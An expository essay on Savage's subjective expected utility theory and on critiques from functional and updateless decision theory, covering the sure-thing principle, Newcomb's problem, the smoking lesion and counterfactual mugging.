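# Savage's subjective expected utility and its critics in AI decision theory

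## Savage's theory: acts, states, consequences and the sure-thing principle

Subjective expected utility theory is an account of how a rational person chooses without knowing all the facts. They act as if they assigned a probability to each way the world might be and a number, called a utility, to each thing that might happen to them, then picked the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The standard version comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he set out seven conditions on a person's preferences and proved that anyone who meets them chooses in this way. Some of the theory's more recent critics study how an ideal artificial intelligence should decide. Functional decision theorists deny that one may always hold the state of the world fixed while varying the act. Some defenders of updateless choice, which means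 following the plan that looked best before any observation, reject the sure-thing principle, Savage's best-known idea.

### What Savage wanted

*On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) describes two sets of predecessors to Savage. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy derived probabilities from betting. Roughly, your probability for an event is the price at which you would take either side of a bet on it. This works only if money already measures what you care about. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took probabilities as known, as in a lottery, and derived utilities from a person's preferences among lotteries. Savage wanted to derive both probability and utility from preferences, without assuming either.

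Savage also wanted to justify maximizing expected utility. Joyce (1999) explains in *Savage's Theory* that Savage thought one could accept his conditions as norms of rationality without already believing in expected utility, so the theorem would give a reason to maximize it.

Savage used "prefers f to g" to mean, loosely, that the person would choose f if f and g were the only options. He thought it important that preferences could be determined, at least in principle, from a person's choices rather than from their answers to introspective questions. He meant his conditions on preference mainly for his own use, "to police my own decisions for consistency". He admitted that he could not refute someone who broke them and did not mind. He could only report that when he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much as he did when he found a contradiction in his beliefs, and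 that one of the three preferences then went away.

### The four basic terms

A state describes everything relevant that the chooser is uncertain about, and an event is a set of states. A consequence is anything that happens to the chooser and matters to them. Savage allowed consequences to involve money, health, the well-being of others, and even the will of God. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state.

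Savage's example is making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies unbroken beside it. Savage considered three acts, but two are enough here.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |

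Each row fully defines an act, so Savage would count two courses of action as the same act if they had the same consequence in every state.

The scheme can accommodate further uncertainties and later decisions. Suppose the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. Then there are four states instead of two, because each state must also specify whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Suppose a spoiled omelet would force a further decision about breakfast. Then "break into bowl" splits into several acts, one of which is to break the egg into the bowl and have toast in case of disaster. A whole plan, with instructions for every contingency, therefore counts as a single act, chosen once. Savage called it preposterous to plan one's entire life this way, and supposed that people in practice apply the theory to small worlds that leave most things out.

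Savage did exclude one kind of uncertainty, which is uncertainty about logic. His idealized person makes no logical mistakes, and so cannot be unsure about, say, the ten-thousandth digit of pi.

### The seven postulates

- P1: The chooser can rank any two acts (indifference is allowed), and the ranking is transitive.
- P2: A preference between two acts does not depend on what they yield in states where they agree.
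- P3: The ranking of consequences stays the same whichever event obtains, leaving aside events that the chooser treats as virtually impossible.
- P4: Which of two events the chooser would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: The chooser is not indifferent between all consequences.
- P6: If the chooser prefers one act to another, one can cut the states into events so small that changing either act on any one of them, to any consequence at all, leaves the preference standing.
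- P7: If an act is at least as good as every consequence that a second act might yield, it is at least as good as the second act, and likewise with "at least as bad".

P2 needs a full statement. Let B be an event, and take four acts f, g, f′ and g′ such that

1. outside B, f agrees with g, and f′ agrees with g′;
2. on B, f agrees with f′, and g agrees with g′.

Then the chooser prefers f to g exactly when the chooser prefers f′ to g′.

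Pawitan and Lee illustrate this with bets on a race between three horses.

| Bet | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| g | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| f′ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| g′ | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Let B be the event that horse 1 or horse 2 wins. If horse 3 wins, f and g both pay nothing, while f′ and g′ both pay $100. So under P2 anyone who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′. These really are different choices: f is a bet on horse 1, whereas f′ is a bet against horse 2. But a maximizer of expected utility has to treat them alike. The difference in expected utility between f and g is

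[P(horse 1) − P(horse 2)] × [u($100) − u($0)],

and the difference between f′ and g′ is the same expression, because the third column adds an equal amount to both bets in a pair and cancels. People do sometimes break P2, most famously in the choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised.

### Conditional preference

P2 also gives a meaning to "prefers f to g given B" without mentioning learning or knowledge. Suppose one new bet pays $100, $0 and $40 on the three horses, and another pays $0, $100 and $70. To determine which the person prefers given that horse 3 loses, Savage replaces both bets' payoffs on horse 3 with the same amount and sees which bet the person picks. If that amount is $0, the choice is f against g. If it is $100, the choice is f′ against g′. P2 ensures that the result is the same for every common amount. Otherwise, the preference given that horse 3 loses might not be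 well defined. Savage then calls an event null, or virtually impossible, if the person is indifferent between all acts given that event.

Savage analysed a choice between acts f and g that a person makes only after finding out whether event B obtains. The person has four plans, each of which is itself an act: take f either way, take g either way, take f if B obtains and g otherwise, or take g if B obtains and f otherwise. Savage showed that some best plan takes g when B obtains if and only if the person does not prefer f to g given B. So the plan the person likes best in advance agrees with their conditional preferences.

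### The theorem

For finitely many states one can write the result as follows. There is a probability P over states and a utility u over consequences such that the chooser ranks acts by the sum

Σ P(s) u(f(s)), taken over all states s.

The probability P is unique. The utility u is unique up to scale and zero point, so we can replace it with au + b for any positive a and any b, much as we can switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

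The finite sum is a simplification, as Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D*. Savage's theorem needs infinitely many states because of P6. The egg's two states would not satisfy the postulates by themselves, but one could expand the set of states to include the outcomes of as many coin tosses as necessary.

The proof gets probability first. Someone holds a brown egg and a white egg, and we offer a dollar for correctly guessing that one of them is good. If the person stakes the dollar on the brown egg, then that egg's being good is the more probable event for them. P4 guarantees the same answer for a penny. This gives only an ordering of events, and P6 turns the ordering into numbers by allowing ever finer cuts, such as the 2ⁿ possible sequences of n coin tosses. Savage next showed that acts with finitely many consequences are equivalent whenever they give each consequence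 the same probability. At that point acts behave like lotteries, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument supplies u. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible consequences, provided their utility is bounded. (In the 1972 edition Savage added that he and Peter Fishburn had since discovered, to his surprise, that the postulates imply bounded utility anyway.)

P is unique only if we require a consequence to have the same utility in every state. Suppose a person's choices fit a probability of 1/2 for each of two states. They fit equally well a probability of 1/4 for the first state and 3/4 for the second, if we double all utilities in the first state and multiply those in the second by 2/3. Every product of probability and utility stays the same, so we could not distinguish the two descriptions by observing the person's choices. Baccelli concludes that Savage's axioms do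 not give subjective probability a satisfactory basis in behaviour. That seems right, and it means Savage fell somewhat short of his aim, though it does not affect the claim that a consistent chooser acts as an expected utility maximizer.

### The businessman, and why his reasoning is not P2

Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with a story. A businessman is considering buying a piece of property and thinks the outcome of the next presidential election is relevant. He asks himself whether he would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and decides that he would. He reaches the same answer for the Democrat. So he decides to buy, without knowing who will win. Savage wrote that, apart perhaps from P1, he knew of no other principle beyond logic "that finds such ready acceptance".

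Savage chose not to make the sure-thing principle a postulate because it refers to what someone would prefer if they knew something, and his theory has no term for knowledge. He kept it as a "loose" principle that suggests formal postulates, starting with P2.

Pawitan and Lee object that the story does not illustrate P2, though readers often treat it as if it does. The businessman reasons by dominance when he compares two acts, buying and not buying, and finds that buying is better in each case. P2 concerns four acts and requires that the preference within one pair match the preference within the other, but the story contains only one pair.

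The sure-thing principle follows from P2 and transitivity, as the businessman example shows. Suppose a hybrid act in which he buys if the Democrat wins and does not buy if the Republican wins. Buying outright differs from the hybrid only if the Republican wins, and he prefers buying given that event, so by P2 he prefers buying outright to the hybrid. The hybrid differs from not buying only if the Democrat wins, and he also prefers buying given that event, so by P2 he prefers the hybrid to not buying. By transitivity, he prefers buying outright to not buying. *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2* (Liu, 2017) gives this proof in general form.

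Liu also shows that the converse does not hold. His counterexample has two events, two consequences and four acts. It could describe a guest who will get tea or coffee depending on a coin toss, and who likes both equally but hates not knowing which is coming.

| Act | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tea | tea |
| 2 | coffee | tea |
| 3 | tea | coffee |
| 4 | coffee | coffee |

The guest prefers acts 1 and 4 to acts 2 and 3, which violates P2. With tea fixed on tails, the guest prefers tea on heads (1 over 2), but with coffee fixed on tails, the guest prefers coffee on heads (4 over 3). These preferences still satisfy the informal principle. Liu counts f as weakly preferred to g given heads only if f is at least as good as g whatever outcome the two acts share on tails, and here neither drink meets that condition against the other. The "if" part of the principle is therefore never met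 for two different acts, so the principle holds vacuously. P2 is thus strictly stronger, and one can accept the businessman's reasoning while rejecting P2, although accepting it means little when the principle never settles a choice.

In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) prove that, given P1, P2 is equivalent to a dominance condition. This is consistent with the point above, because their condition is more demanding than Liu's. It divides the states into events and compares f with g on each event, with both acts replaced by the same act h everywhere else. If, for even one choice of h, f is at least as good as g on every event, then f must be at least as good as g overall, and strictly better if it was strictly better on some event. In the guest's case, when h is tea, tea beats coffee on heads and on tails, so act 1 should beat act 4, but when h is coffee, act 4 should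 beat act 1. The guest cannot satisfy both requirements. Whether P2 is "just dominance" thus depends on how much evidence one asks for before granting that someone prefers f given an event.

Baccelli and Hartmann's second result is that P3 is also equivalent to a dominance condition. Here f and g each have a single fixed consequence on each event, and the condition compares these consequences directly. They argue that Savage meant his loosely stated sure-thing principle to cover both P2 and P3, and they combine the two dominance conditions into one that is equivalent to both postulates together. Their reading fits Savage's text, which uses the principle to motivate both. Most later writers use "sure-thing principle" for P2 alone, so an argument against "the sure-thing principle" may not apply to P3.

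### Two assumptions in the framework

Savage's sum uses the same P(s) for every act, which makes sense only if the choice of act does not bear on which state obtains. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, gives an example where this condition fails. A manager bets on two promotions. One is her own employee's, which she can grant or refuse after taking the bet. The other is a stranger's, which she cannot influence and considers as likely as not.

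| Bet | Both promoted | Stranger only | Employee only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | $50 | $0 | $40 | $30 |
| g | $0 | $50 | $40 | $30 |
| f′ | $50 | $0 | $10 | $100 |
| g′ | $0 | $50 | $10 | $100 |

The bets in each pair agree if the stranger is not promoted, so P2 applies. If the manager holds f, she promotes her employee and has an even chance of $50 or $40. If she holds g, she does best to refuse, which gives her an even chance of $50 or $30. So she prefers f to g. But she prefers g′ to f′, because holding g′ and refusing gives her $50 or $100, and nothing she can do with f′ is as good. These preferences violate P2, but they are not foolish. The obvious repair is to treat the employee's promotion as part of what she does and not as part of the state.

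The scope of that repair depends on which kind of independence it requires. Baccelli quotes Joyce as requiring that the probabilities of the states be independent of the choice of action. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* gives a narrower condition, that the agent does not believe she can causally influence which state obtains. The two conditions differ when a state is correlated with the choice but not caused by it, as in Newcomb's problem, where someone has already acted on a prediction of what the agent will do.

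The other assumption is that preferences cover every function from states to consequences, whether or not anybody could perform it. These functions include constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state. Savage needs them because he defines a preference between two consequences as a preference between the corresponding constant acts. His discussion of P3 shows how odd they can be. Someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, and does not know whether there will be water nearby. Savage insists that a consequence is something like "a refreshing swim with friends", not owning the suit. There must then be an act that yields the refreshing swim even in states where the picnic is nowhere near water.

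Later work has reduced the need for such acts. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, show that two constant acts are enough, provided the chooser is not indifferent between them and the theory assigns utilities only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Bradley (2007) obtained a result similar to Savage's without assuming preferences over all functions, by adding a different kind of structure. Simply deleting the impossible acts weakens P2, however, because P2 constrains a person only where all four acts exist. If the businessman has to sign before the election, he cannot perform the hybrid act of buying under one winner and not under the other, and without that act P2 no longer requires him to buy given his two answers.

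## The functional decision theorists' objection: the state cannot always be held fixed

Newcomb's problem is the standard case of a choice that is correlated with a state but does not cause it. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. Your choice cannot change what is in the opaque box.

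| Act | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes ("two-boxing") resembles the businessman's reasoning about the election. You would rather have both if you knew that the opaque box was full, and also if you knew that it was empty, so you should take both without knowing. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, and dollars are treated as units of utility, taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand.

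Sure-thing reasoning needs some restriction anyway. A student who will either pass or fail an exam would prefer, in either case, not to have studied. She should still study, because studying makes her likelier to pass. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) restricts the dominance principle so that someone who would pick A over B whether X is true or false should pick A, provided that "our choice cannot causally affect X". He credits Nozick with the idea that dominance should apply only where the states are causally independent of the acts. The restriction blocks the student's argument for not studying but not the argument for two-boxing. Causal decision theorists, who choose the act with the best expected causal effects, therefore take both boxes. Anyone who wants to take one box has to explain why causal independence is not enough to justify dominance reasoning.

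### Changing the output of a decision function

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) start by explaining the predictor's accuracy. She has a model of how you reason, perhaps a mental picture or a computer simulation, and bases her prediction on what the model does. They compare you and the model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure the other does too. Both displays depend on the output of the same function, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence.

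Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down a calculator's answer, what she writes also depends on the function the calculator computes. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, that is coincidence rather than dependence, because the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one.

Functional decision theory (FDT) tells you to choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it. One can see the difference from causal decision theory (CDT) in a diagram where arrows run from each variable to whatever depends on it. To evaluate an act, a follower of CDT sets the variable for the physical act, updates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest alone. The prediction is not downstream, so the box is as likely to be full under one act as under the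 other. A follower of FDT instead sets the variable for the output of her decision function. Her act is downstream of that variable, and so is the prediction. If the output is "take one box", the box is full with probability 0.99, and if it is "take both", with probability 0.01. She therefore calculates:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

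She believes only that if her procedure had produced a different result, a good model of it would have too. She does not think a signal travels back in time.

In a passage headed "An Aside on Dominance", Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to the argument for two-boxing. Comparing the two acts within the "full" column means imagining that you act differently while the prediction stays the same. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator answers 3159 to 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. On their view, dominance doesn't independently support CDT, because it just restates how CDT compares acts. Every method of working out what would happen if you acted otherwise has its own notion of dominance. Taking both boxes dominates if you hold fixed whatever your act does not cause, but switching from one box to two makes you poorer if you instead hold fixed the match between prediction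 and act.

This seems right, and it also applies to FDT, which has its own dominance principle. The fact that followers of FDT never violate that principle is no evidence for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and base their case for FDT on how much utility the followers of each theory end up with.

### Accuracy as a state

One can write the same problem with different states.

| Act | Predictor accurate (99%) | Predictor inaccurate (1%) |
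|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither act dominates, and Savage's formula again gives $990,000 against $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares treat accuracy as this kind of chance event in their own model of the problem.

Savage's postulates do not determine which table to use. For Pawitan and Lee, a state is a description sufficient to compute the consequence of each act, and both pairs of states meet that condition. Maximizing expected utility satisfies P2 whether the states are "accurate" and "inaccurate" or "full" and "empty".

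The tables differ on the requirement that the choice must not bear on the state, which can be read probabilistically or causally. If the states must have the same probability whichever act you choose, "accurate" qualifies, since its probability is 99% either way, and "full" does not. If you must be unable to influence the state causally, "full" qualifies and "accurate" does not, because once the box is full, taking one box makes the prediction accurate and taking two makes it inaccurate.

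A finer set of states can accommodate both sides. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter distinguish states by what each act would yield. Newcomb's problem has two acts with two possible payoffs each, which makes four states.

| State | One box would yield | Both boxes would yield |
|---|---|---|
| Full whatever you do | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty whatever you do | $0 | $1,000 |
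| Prediction right whatever you do | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Prediction wrong whatever you do | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The causal theorist gives all the probability to the first two rows, while the functional theorist gives 99% to the third row and 1% to the fourth. Both can then apply Savage's formula without breaking his rules. They disagree only about how the payoffs depend on the choice, and Savage's theory does not settle that, just as it does not settle whether the sixth egg is rotten.

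The two-column table with "full" and "empty" cannot represent how the functional theorist values the acts. If someone removes the $1,000 from the transparent box, taking one box and taking both have the same consequence in each state, so Savage would count them as a single act. FDT still values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $10,000.

Another option is to keep "full" and "empty" and let their probabilities vary with the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes formulas that do this by replacing P(s) with the probability of the state if one performs the act. Using 0.99 for "full if I take one box" and 0.01 for "full if I take both" gives the two familiar totals, but the formula is no longer Savage's. *Causality* (2018) makes a related change for ordinary causal influence. The decision maker first picks a policy that forces some variables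 to take certain values, then picks a Savage act over the remaining ones.

### The smoking lesion

If anyone could redescribe the states at will, they could justify some very bad decisions. The philosopher Brian Skyrms imagined a world in which smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. If the states are "no cancer" and "cancer", the payoffs are the same as in the first Newcomb table, with smoking in place of taking both boxes.

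Alternatively, the states can be "the usual pattern holds", meaning that smokers get cancer and abstainers do not, and "the usual pattern fails". If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, the pattern holds with probability 99%. Abstaining then has an expected payoff of $990,000, against $11,000 for smoking, even though abstaining would not protect you from cancer.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that you should smoke. The lesion does not contain a model of your reasoning, so in their diagram the cancer is not downstream of your decision function. They therefore hold the cancer fixed, and smoking is better by ordinary dominance. They accept "accurate" as a state in Newcomb's problem but reject "the usual pattern holds" as a state here because they have already judged what depends on what.

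They also offer a test that does not presuppose FDT. Someone who follows CDT would gladly bind herself to taking one box before the prediction, since that would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would see no point in binding herself not to smoke. Yudkowsky had used this argument in 2010 to answer Nozick, who asked one-boxers why they follow dominance in cases like the lesion but not in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky also tried a lesion-like problem about ice cream on four friends. Three of them took one box in Newcomb's problem, and all three ended up following dominance with the ice cream. He acknowledges that the sample is tiny, but it suggests that the combination of answers is not just something philosophers invented.

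So a predictor's 99% accuracy does not by itself determine what a follower of FDT should do. A predictor might achieve it using birthplace and exam grades, with no model of anyone's reasoning. The correlation would then resemble the one in the lesion case, and FDT would recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT fails to recommend one-boxing in most instances of Newcomb's problem, although the appeal of one-boxing was a main reason for proposing the theory. A defender can fairly answer that FDT was always about a particular kind of dependence, but then the slogan "one-boxers get rich" supports FDT only where that dependence is present.

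### What the objection is aimed at

Yudkowsky and Soares object to one way of applying a framework like Savage's, in which the contents of the box serve as the states. They do not claim to refute any of his postulates, and they mention him only in a footnote on early formalizations of decision theory. Their opponents are the causal decision theorists. FDT is itself an expected utility theory, and they argue that it meets the conditions of a representation theorem that Joyce published in 1999. The theorem derives expected utility maximization from conditions on preference and belief but leaves open how to judge what would happen if one acted, so causal and evidential theorists can use it too.

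In *On Functional Decision Theory*, which is based on his referee's report on an earlier version of the paper, Schwarz (2018) doubts that Joyce's theorem extends to FDT. The theorem requires that when you suppose you perform an act, you are certain under that supposition that you perform it. FDT instead has you suppose that your decision function has a certain output. For example, a blackmailer might approach only people she expects to pay. If your function's output is "refuse", she probably never approaches you, in which case you never refuse anyone. Schwarz also asks which conditions on preference a functional theorist rejects. For Newcomb's problem, the four-state table suggests that the functional theorist rejects none of Savage's conditions, only the causal theorist's rule about what may count as a state.

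### The causal theorist's reply

Causal theorists defend that rule by arguing that you should hold fixed whatever you cannot affect. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defines "the predictor is correct" as the event that she predicts one box and you take one, or predicts two and you take two. That event includes your act, so you can hardly hold it fixed while you choose. Neal quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who insisted on weighting acts by your unconditional degrees of belief in "dependency hypotheses", which describe how outcomes depend on what you do. The rows of the four-state table are such hypotheses. Lewis would say that once the predictor has left, you should give credence only to the first two.

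Neal asks how the predictor works. With present-day methods, she could use statistical patterns to predict accurately enough for the two standard theories to disagree, but her predictions would be far from perfect. Neal thinks it is clear that one should then take both boxes. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, you cannot tell whether you are the simulation, and if you are, your choice causes the box to be filled or left empty, so even CDT recommends taking one box. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, a critic of FDT, reports in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that many functional decision theorists defend one-boxing in the same way.

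So the two theories agree more often than one might expect. If the predictor relies on crude statistics, FDT probably also recommends taking both boxes. If she simulates you, both theories can recommend taking only one. They still disagree when the predictor models your reasoning accurately without creating a simulation that you might be. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for such a predictor, since theirs might use notes on scratch paper. If Neal is right that only simulation gives near-perfect accuracy, this predictor would have to be noticeably fallible.

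Schwarz disputes the calculator comparison. When we ask what would happen if you took one box, he says, we imagine that your decision function recommends taking one box and that you take it, which is possible even if the predictor got it wrong. He seems to be right about a predictor who errs 1% of the time, since the "inaccurate" column describes that situation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in effect, that imperfect accuracy weakens the dependence without removing it, just as a cosmic ray might make a calculator err. Their reply may justify giving such scenarios a low probability, but it does not show that they are absurd.

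### Supposing that a function had a different output

Schwarz thinks it is FDT that relies on impossible scenarios. What a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. If your decision function returns "take one box", then supposing that it returns "take both" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336. Mathematicians accept that anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. And if you supposed the falsehood while remaining certain of the arithmetic that rules it out, your degrees of belief would no longer obey the laws of probability.

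Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory theory here "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time". They think the difficulty is technical, since mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures before anyone knows whether they are true, and people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them. They add that CDT has a similar problem in a deterministic world, where an agent must consider acts she was never going to perform. The parallel is imperfect, because an act she will not perform is still logically possible. Savage's framework does not help, since his idealized person is never unsure about logic or mathematics. It can represent the functional theorist's answer as a probability of 99% for "prediction right whatever you do", but it cannot explain where the number comes from.

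The missing theory would also have to specify which agents count as running the same function. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full version of FDT needs an account of "algorithmic similarity" as well as of logical counterfactuals. Schwarz gives an example of why this matters. Suppose that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather exist miserably than not at all. You also have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist. So FDT recommends having children, and your life is worse than that of someone who follows CDT.

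Cases like this also challenge the claim that followers of FDT do better. Schwarz points out that whether they do depends on what one measures. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better than those who refuse, but people known to refuse face fewer blackmailers. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains more generally that writers on all sides say one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. If dominance cannot decide between the theories, functional theorists need such a definition more than anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no formal account of which problems are fair tests.

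### What the causal version of the principle costs

Causal theorists have more than intuition to support their restricted principle. Zaffalon and Miranda (2021), in *The Sure Thing*, argue that the sure-thing principle is not a truth of logic and can fail, but they derive it in causal settings from coherence, a consistency requirement, and causal independence. Their derivation explains why the student's argument fails and the businessman's succeeds. It will not persuade a functional theorist, who denies that causal independence is the relevant kind of independence when somebody is predicting you.

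In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow proves that the causal version of the principle leads to advice that can change as you make up your mind. Suppose your choice does not causally affect whether an event E happens, and options A and B are equally rational given that E is false. The principle says that A is then at least as rational as B overall if and only if A is at least as rational as B given E. CDT satisfies this principle, and its advice can be unstable in this way. In Gallow's example, you are a time traveller trying to save the library of Alexandria. One of two generals has orders to burn it, and you know from history that it burned. The more confident you are that you will stop the left general, the more likely it is that the right one has the orders, and the better it seems to stop the right one instead.

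A stable theory, in Gallow's sense, ranks your acts using only the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act. It ignores how likely you think you are to choose each act. Gallow proves that no stable theory satisfies the causal principle if it also meets two modest conditions. The first is, roughly, that the theory never recommends an act whose best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of every alternative. The second is that, for people who are neutral about risk, the theory treats an expected amount like a known amount.

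A simple example illustrates the proof. A dollar is in one of two boxes, A or B. With some small probability δ, it is in A whatever you do. Otherwise, a perfect predictor has put it in the box you will not choose. If the dollar is in A regardless, A is the better choice. If the predictor placed it, the boxes are symmetrical, so neither is better. By the causal principle, A is therefore better overall.

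| | Given that you choose A | Given that you choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A | δ | 1 |
| Value of B | 1 − δ | 0 |

The principle also implies that a ranking must stay the same if we add a chance, linked to one of the choices, that both boxes pay the same fixed amount. Gallow shows that we may therefore add a constant to any column or multiply it by a positive number. Subtracting δ from the first column and then dividing by 1 − 2δ changes its entries to 0 and 1. The table is now symmetrical, so neither box is better, which contradicts the earlier result. A second proof, with a somewhat stronger condition, covers a weaker principle closer to P2, in which A and B lead to the same outcome whenever E is false.

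One therefore has to give up either stable advice or the causal sure-thing principle. Evidential decision theory, which favours the act that would be the best news, is stable but violates the principle. The theorem does not apply to FDT, because FDT is not stable in Gallow's sense. It can give different advice in Newcomb's problem and in the smoking lesion even when payoffs and conditional probabilities are the same, since its advice also depends on which correlations come from a shared function.

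## Updateless choice that keeps the sure-thing principle

FDT also differs from the standard theories in how an agent should respond to an observation. A follower of causal or evidential decision theory (EDT) first updates her probabilities on what she has seen, then picks the best act. In the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent instead picks a policy, which is a plan that assigns an action to every observation she might make. In this updateless choice, she judges policies by the probabilities she had before observing anything, then carries out the best one. This can lead her to do something that, by Savage's definition, she prefers not to do given what she now knows. She can still satisfy P2, because an updateless agent can be an ordinary maximizer of expected utility whose acts, in Savage's sense, are whole policies.

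### Choosing without updating

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) presents an early version of the idea. Dai imagines an AI that receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output. Any program that runs the AI's code on that input will get the same output. Dai treats the physical world as such a program, and gives the AI a list of programs the world might be, each with a fixed weight. The AI returns the output that leads to the highest weighted total utility. It never sets a program's weight to zero because of something it has seen.

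Such an AI can still learn from experience. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the ball will be red and earns a score for accuracy. Its best first answer is 1/2. If the first ball is red, its best second answer is 4/9, just as with ordinary updating. Its answer to the input "one red ball so far" affects its score only in runs where a red ball came first. All the other runs add the same amount to the total whatever that answer is, so they cancel, as the third horse did in the bets that illustrated P2. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, by the blogger cousin_it (2010), gives the same explanation of the general point, that updating makes a difference only when an agent's response to one observation affects what happens to her when she observes something else, for instance because somebody predicts the response.

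The cancelling depends on Dai's stated assumption that the AI cares about what happens in one program independently of what happens in another. Without this assumption, one cannot split the AI's preferences into weights and utilities, and the AI needs a utility for each combination of histories. The assumption plays the same role as P2, and updateless choice neither requires it nor rules it out. Scott Garrabrant, for example, defends updateless choice without expected utility.

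Updateless choice is also separate from the dispute about subjunctive dependence. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli 2023) adds a variable for the agent's policy to the usual causal diagram. It then classifies theories by whether the agent treats her choice as evidence, as a cause, or as the output of a function that others may also compute. It also classifies them by whether she chooses an action using revised probabilities or a policy using the original ones. The possible combinations give six theories. FDT combines the function view with updateless choice, but there is also an updateless version of CDT.

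### The counterfactual mugging

The standard test case is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and extremely reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks you for $100. On tails, Omega gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. (Nesov's version swaps heads and tails.) The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking you to pay. Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. You will never meet Omega again, paying has no other effects, and you could not have signed a contract to pay because you had not heard of the game before the toss.

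Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and being someone who refuses has an expected value of $0. Once the coin has landed heads, refusing leaves you $100 better off. Testing whether paying violates P2 requires including the acts that Omega's rules make impossible.

| Act | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the $100, win on tails | $0 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
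| Pay, win on tails | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Keep the $100, win nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay, win nothing | −$100 | $0 | −$50 |

An agent who ranks the acts in this order satisfies P2. She would rather keep the $100 on heads whatever she gets on tails, so she prefers the first row to the second and the third to the fourth. She would also rather win the $10,000 on tails whatever happens on heads. Refusing is therefore better given heads, and paying is better given tails. The sure-thing principle does not apply because neither policy is better in both cases, and she prefers paying overall because $10,000 outweighs $100.

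She rejects a further rule, that once you observe an event you must act on your preference given that event. Savage showed that the best plan made in advance agrees with a person's conditional preferences, but he assumed that the person could choose separately for each event, so all four plans were available. Here only the plans in the second and third rows are available. No policy combines keeping the $100 on heads with winning on tails, so she cannot choose for heads without also choosing for tails.

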